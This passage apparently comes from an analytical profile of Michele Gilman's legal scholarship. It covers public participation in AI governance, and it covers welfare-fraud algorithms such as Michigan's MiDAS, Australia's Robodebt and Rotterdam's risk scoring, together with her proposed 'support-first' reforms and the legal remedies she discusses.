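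Her main legal model is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of a project that might significantly affect the environment, and to involve the public, before approving it. Gilman reports that this process can improve environmental outcomes and lead agencies to abandon unpopular projects. She cites a 2008 National Academies review that found participation was associated with better results on average, although agencies that consult the public well may also be better run in other ways. In her 2020 article, she compares privacy to a natural resource because it is very hard to recover once lost.

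The brief advises agencies to involve people before deciding to adopt a system, hold meetings when working people can attend, pay for things like childcare, interpreters and technical advisers, and be honest about which decisions are still open. Above all, Gilman wants a statute that defines participation and lets people enforce their right to it. Her example of a weak law is a federal one that required states to seek "stakeholder input" when they adopted apps that track home-care workers. The law did not define the term, and labor and disability advocates had no part in the decisions. Nancy Morrell, who cares for her disabled sister, could not get into the app for several weeks and was paid late.

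Critics say that participation is slow and expensive and that ordinary people lack the expertise. Gilman thinks better decisions can save money later, and that people don't need to know how to build an algorithm to have an opinion about how it should affect their lives. She takes the risk of empty consultation more seriously. In the 2020 article, she uses Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", whose eight rungs run from manipulation to citizen control, with consultation in the middle. She also quotes her Baltimore colleague Jaime Alison Lee, who warns that "a cosmetic process invariably favors those already in power".

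Even a sincere agency faces a trade-off, because a small group that meets for several days usually has more influence than a large survey but leaves most people out. Gilman suggests combining methods and making representatives accountable to the communities they come from.

### Participation at the scale of commercial AI

Community participation is harder to arrange for commercial AI than for a highway project, which has a location and neighbors, because a company may sell the same software in dozens of places. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) examines this difficulty. Meg Young of Data & Society was the lead author, and Gilman was one of six coauthors. They compared how community participation and commercial AI usually operate, then used case studies to show how investment had supported participation in designing and governing AI. Case studies like these can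 show that participation is possible, but they can't establish how often it succeeds.

The authors found three conflicts. Companies tend to develop AI centrally, while participation is spread across many communities. Companies work with groups they can define and count from data, while people who organize usually decide for themselves what they have in common, as the Brooklyn tenants did. Companies value public input when it improves the product, while supporters of participation value it for its own sake.

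This is a serious problem for Gilman's advice to involve people at every stage. Suppose a vendor has already sold a home-care algorithm to ten states. A public meeting in Baltimore might persuade Maryland not to buy it, but the people at the meeting would have little chance of changing the design. Young and colleagues think such conflicts can be resolved, but they argue that participation needs large investments, as commercial AI did to reach its present scale. Companies invested in AI because they expected a return, however, and participation offers them a much smaller one. The money would probably have to come from governments or be required by law, which makes Gilman's case for a statute more important.

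Companies' voluntary efforts have not been encouraging. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) observes that some teams ask people about one narrow part of a system, such as how to measure its performance. It is unclear how such methods could extend to larger decisions about data collection or the purpose of a model. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites research showing that most recent projects inform or consult people without sharing control. It also describes more promising work, including a project in which journalists helped design a language model under their own control.

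These findings are a good reason not to rely on companies' goodwill. They are less relevant to Gilman's proposal, since an enforceable right to participate might produce better results than voluntary consultation.

Government may be a more realistic place to start, because an agency can refuse to buy a system. In *Gear Shift*, Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) report that public input is still rarely a strong part of government decisions about technology. They argue that the best time to ask for it is before an agency begins purchasing. The Data & Society primer recommends announcing plans early, including in informal social media posts, and showing the public how projects are funded. This advice to agencies is not evidence that any system has changed. The clearest success in Gilman's work is still the Brooklyn building, where tenants had to fight a plan the landlord had already announced.

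## Welfare-fraud algorithms and the rules she proposes

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a thirty-year-old computer system with the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly everyone who investigated fraud. Over the next two years, MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. Most of the accusations the state later reviewed were wrong. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, uses MiDAS as its main American case. Gilman argues that many benefit systems are "fraud-first", meaning they treat applicants as suspects from the start. She wants governments to build "support-first" systems that start by helping applicants.

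### How MiDAS found people guilty

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with other records, going back six years. This was a reasonable way to find cases worth checking, since someone who draws unemployment benefits while working may be breaking the rules. But claimants reported their earnings week by week, and MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, then checked the weekly reports against that average.

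Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for the first eight weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then loses her job. Her $5,200 in earnings averages $400 a week over the quarter. She correctly reports earning nothing in each of the last five weeks, but MiDAS compares those reports with the $400 average and treats all five as false. The average would be accurate for someone with the same pay every week, but people who claim unemployment benefits usually have a gap in their earnings.

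MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her account on the agency's website and gave her ten days to answer. The agency did not email, write or call to tell her about it. If she had found another job years earlier, she had no reason to log in. If she missed the deadline, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded that she had committed fraud. No employee considered whether she had lied, made a mistake or told the truth.

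Any benefits the accused claimant was receiving stopped at once. The agency demanded the old benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. If she had received $300 in each of the five weeks, she could owe $1,500 and a $6,000 penalty. The letter did not explain the facts behind the accusation, and the agency often sent it to the wrong address or failed to send it. She had thirty days to appeal, but most people learned of the accusation after the deadline. More than 90 percent of calls to the agency's help line went unanswered. The state seized tax refunds and took money from people's wages, and the penalties it collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million.

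Gilman takes much of this account from a 2019 federal appeals court opinion, which draws partly on the plaintiffs' complaint. The state's later conduct supports the account. Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015, and in 2017 it refunded $20.8 million and passed a law requiring human involvement.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review of about 22,000 findings. The error rate may have been different for the rest, but even if they were all correct, MiDAS was wrong about 20,000 times, or in roughly half of all cases. The number of bankruptcies is less certain. Gilman writes in her introduction that more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy, citing the magazine *Undark*, but later gives a figure of over 11,000, citing *The Markup*. She does not reconcile the two, and neither figure shows how many people would have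 gone bankrupt anyway.

### The same mistake in Australia, a different one in the Netherlands

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used similar arithmetic on a larger scale. The government compared benefit payments with tax returns and averaged a year's income across fortnights, which gives the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work. In December 2016 a whistleblower at the benefits agency warned *The Guardian* that the system was fatally flawed, according to *The Shakedown State* (Eubanks, 2022). The government kept it going until November 2019, by which time about 526,000 people had received illegitimate debt notices. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority instead used an algorithm to predict which parents were likely to cheat, with nationality as a risk factor. As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations of fraud, more than 1,600 children went into foster care,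 and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Australians who still had their old payslips could show that the sum was wrong, but Dutch parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out why the tax authority suspected them.

Gilman writes that Robodebt accused people of fraud, but the study she cites for the number of people calls the letters debt notices. The slip is odd because she herself proposes that officials stop treating overpayments as fraud.

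### How her account of fraud changed

Gilman (2020) wrote in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* that people receiving benefits rarely committed fraud. Less than 1 percent of food stamp benefits went to ineligible households, and most of those overpayments came from mistakes by recipients, caseworkers or programmers. In Medicaid, health care providers committed most of the fraud.

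Then millions of people lost their jobs in the pandemic, and understaffed agencies moved unemployment claims entirely online. Criminal groups used stolen identities to file claims in bulk, often in several states at once. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates that $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11 to 15 percent of the total, went to fraudulent claims. Gilman described some of this in a 2022 essay on identity verification, and in 2026 it is central to her argument. She now says large-scale benefits fraud is real, but organized criminals commit most of it.

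She still thinks that claimants themselves rarely cheat. In one of her examples, the Social Security Administration used AI in 2025 to check 110,000 claims made by phone and found two with a high probability of fraud. There is less evidence for benefits in general, because federal agencies do not calculate how much of their improper spending is due to fraud. For unemployment insurance, Gilman cites an official estimate that intentional fraud made up about a quarter of overpayments before the pandemic. Since about 10.6 percent of payments were improper in 2019, this suggests that fraud accounted for roughly 2 or 3 percent of benefits, a small share but not a trivial sum.

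The answer also depends on what counts as fraud. The legal scholar Kaaryn Gustafson found that some parents on cash assistance broke the rules by hiding money they earned babysitting or cutting hair, or received from relatives. Gilman replies that nobody can live on the benefits, which average $517 a month, so the state creates much of the fraud it punishes. This is a good argument for raising benefits and against prosecuting these parents, but it does not show that such fraud is rare.

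### The case for predicting fraud

Organized theft gives governments a stronger reason to use predictive software than they had in 2020. Governments have a duty to protect public money, and a computer can compare millions of claims that no caseworker would see together. Zajko (2023) explains in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that machine learning is especially good at finding patterns such as hidden signs of fraud. A system like MiDAS looks for mismatched records, but thieves with complete stolen identities may file claims with no mismatches. An agency therefore has to look for links between claims, such as hundreds of payments going to one bank account.

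How well fraud prediction works depends heavily on how common fraud is. A program might catch 90 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest ones. If 1 claim in 100 is fraudulent, then among 10,000 claims it flags 90 fraudulent ones and 495 honest ones, so about 85 percent of the flagged claims are honest. If 13 in 100 are fraudulent, it flags 1,170 fraudulent claims and 435 honest ones, so most of the flagged claims are fraudulent. The same program could therefore be useful during a wave of organized theft but harmful in an ordinary year.

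Gilman answers mainly by pointing to how the systems that governments have bought have performed. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud. *Wired* and Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the data used to train it. They found that the algorithm used 315 variables, including the length of a person's last romantic relationship and social workers' opinions of claimants' appearance. People who struggled with Dutch were twice as likely as fluent speakers to be flagged. The city's own evaluation found that the algorithm did no better than choosing people at random.

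Her American example is Fraud Detect, a Thomson Reuters product. According to a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, it flagged 1.1 million of California's 10 million early pandemic unemployment claims as suspicious. The state suspended benefits for all of those claimants, and more than 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate. Gilman calls this an accuracy rate of 46 percent. More exactly, at most about 45 percent of the flags were right, and that figure doesn't show how much fraud the software missed among the other 8.9 million claims. A wrongful suspension was serious for someone without wages, even if the state eventually paid.

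These failures are a good reason to distrust vendors' promises, though, as Gilman accepts, a better system might still work. She would let software flag a possible overpayment as long as a person makes the decision, and she thinks agencies could learn from banks and insurers, which have more reason to identify fraud accurately.

### Why existing law does not solve the problem

Someone the state falsely accuses has a right to a hearing under *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Gilman considers this right essential but, as she did in 2017, too weak a protection against an error that affects thousands of people. Nationally, nearly 45 percent of people accused of food stamp fraud waive their hearing.

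The lawsuits over MiDAS were slow and often disappointing. One class action against the agency took about ten years to produce a $20 million settlement. In another case, *Cahoo*, the court refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and two contractors eventually paid the few remaining plaintiffs a total of $180,000. The appeals court agreed that MiDAS had many flaws but dismissed the claims against state officials. It found that they had not violated a clearly established right, because the state was taking back past payments and had not cut off current benefits.

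The *Cahoo* plaintiffs also faced a problem Gilman had raised in 2001, whether constitutional protections apply to private contractors. The trial court was willing to treat the contractors as part of the state because they had worked so closely with it that some of one company's staff used state email addresses. A company that sells a finished product and has little further contact with the agency might not be treated this way. States thus have an incentive to supervise their vendors less, when claimants need them to supervise more.

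Winning in court may not get rid of a bad algorithm. Arkansas used one that cut disabled people's home care hours by an average of 43 percent. The state's supreme court blocked it because officials had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The state then adopted the same algorithm under an emergency rule, and the court upheld it.

The scholar Aziz Huq prefers better design and lawsuits against whole systems to individual hearings, because a hearing officer is unlikely to find a flaw in an algorithm's training data. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend each person's right to contest a decision, partly because it respects human dignity. Gilman thinks Kaminski and Urban are too optimistic about what happens at benefit hearings, but she wants both kinds of protection. That seems right, since a well-designed system can still have the wrong facts about a particular person.

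Discrimination law has a different weakness. Under the Constitution, and in private lawsuits under the main civil rights law for federally funded programs, a person has to prove intentional discrimination, but algorithms usually discriminate by accident. A Stanford study found that the federal tax service audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others, although it did not use race to select them. Gilman admits that her analysis is partly speculative because no American court has yet decided a discrimination case about a welfare algorithm. She contrasts the American situation with a 2020 Dutch ruling against SyRI, a fraud detection system used only in "problem neighbourhoods". The court relied on the European right to private life and did not require proof of intent to discriminate.

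Civil rights law generally does not treat poverty as a protected category, and Gilman argued in *Expanding Civil Rights to Combat Digital Discrimination on the Basis of Poverty* (2022) that it should. This would help most where a landlord or lender uses software to screen out poor applicants. It is harder to apply to benefits, because an agency has to ask about income to decide who qualifies. It would also do little against a blunder like MiDAS if courts still required proof of intent.

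Twenty states now have general privacy laws, but these typically exempt state agencies, as California's does. Federal law requires companies that compile reports for benefit decisions to take reasonable care over accuracy, but vendors say it does not cover them. In 2018 the Social Security Administration began using Accurint, a LexisNexis product, to check whether elderly and disabled people on its program for the very poor owned undisclosed property. The search matched only first and last names. A government audit found that 7 percent of the results were false matches, while 4.6 percent were accurate matches that affected someone's eligibility. LexisNexis denied that the federal accuracy rules applied, and the agency cited that position as a reason not to let people contest the findings.

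Gilman connects such products to what Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting and selling personal data. She argues that the same loosely regulated trade in data helps criminals steal identities and helps companies sell software to catch them. Her argument explains Accurint and the pandemic thefts well but MiDAS less well, because the worst MiDAS errors came from bad arithmetic, incomplete agency records and a process that left out the claimant.

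### What a support-first system would do

Gilman would begin by simplifying benefit applications. Plain English, fewer documents and the same requirements across programs would prevent many of the mistakes that agencies later treat as fraud. She cites research finding that simpler procedures do not increase fraud. She also thinks governments should decide how much fraud to tolerate, as shops and credit card companies do, in order to reach people who need help.

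Next, officials would call a discrepancy a "possible overpayment" until a human adjudicator found it more likely than not that the claimant had intended to cheat. Gilman's standard is surprisingly low, since food stamp hearings already require clear and convincing evidence. Her main complaint about those hearings is that judges accept too little evidence of intent. A Colorado study found that judges sometimes inferred it from a signature on a sixteen-page application.

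Gilman proposes that legislators and agencies write benefit rules in a form that computers can apply directly, an approach known as "rules as code". In Colorado, programmers had mistranslated at least 900 rules into code, which led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. She would also have agencies test each system against accuracy standards before using it on claimants, and check for underpayments as well as overpayments. Agencies would not use a system for benefits if it was too complicated to explain.

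Testing is probably the most valuable of these reforms, because it takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent. Michigan could have run MiDAS on a few hundred old cases that investigators had already resolved, and the false accusations against people who had worked for only part of a quarter would have been hard to miss.

Once a system was running, Gilman would require agencies and vendors to publish how many people it accused, how many appealed and how often it was wrong, with separate figures by race, sex, age and disability. Vendors would pay the state a penalty for unfounded accusations. This would encourage them to be careful but could also lead them to flag too little fraud, so the published figures on missed fraud would also matter. Gilman would put standards for accuracy, fairness and security into law, let claimants sue to enforce them, and allow agencies to cancel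 a failing contract without penalty. She has argued since 2020 that affected people should also have a say in the design.

Finally, a person would make every decision about a possible overpayment, and claimants could talk to staff. Gilman knows that this is not enough, because staff, like judges, may defer to the computer, especially when its output matches what they already believe. Human oversight can also fail to catch real fraud. In Minnesota, officials did not properly investigate complaints about groups that were stealing from food and other welfare programs, partly because they feared lawsuits.

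Human review would also be expensive. Americans filed 57.4 million initial unemployment claims in the first five months of the pandemic, and an agency that had to examine every flag by hand could have delayed payments to honest people. Gilman asks for more money for staff and technology but does not estimate how much would be needed. No critic seems to have raised these objections in print yet or published any other reply to the article.

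### The 2026 conference and the Bochum fellowship

Gilman organizes her legal analysis around fairness, accountability and transparency, values that computer scientists also use to judge such systems. The FAccT conference, for which she was a program chair in 2026, takes its name from these values.

From July to September 2026 she was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum, Germany. Her project compares American and European law. Its premise, as described in CAIS's *The Impact of Technology Regulation on Low-Income Communities*, is that Americans often have to fight automated systems with outdated legal tools, while the European Union has stronger privacy and AI laws. According to her CAIS fellow profile, she is paying special attention to Germany and the Netherlands. She planned to study laws and court decisions and to interview lawyers, academics and civil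 society groups about how the rules affect poor people.

The interviews usefully add to her 2020 article on European privacy law, which was mainly about what the rules are meant to do. The Netherlands is a hard test of whether they do it. Its data protection authority fined the tax authority for discrimination in the childcare scandal, but announced the fine in December 2021, almost a year after the government resigned. Gilman plans to write a study of which legal tools and advocacy strategies work best, but has not yet published any findings.
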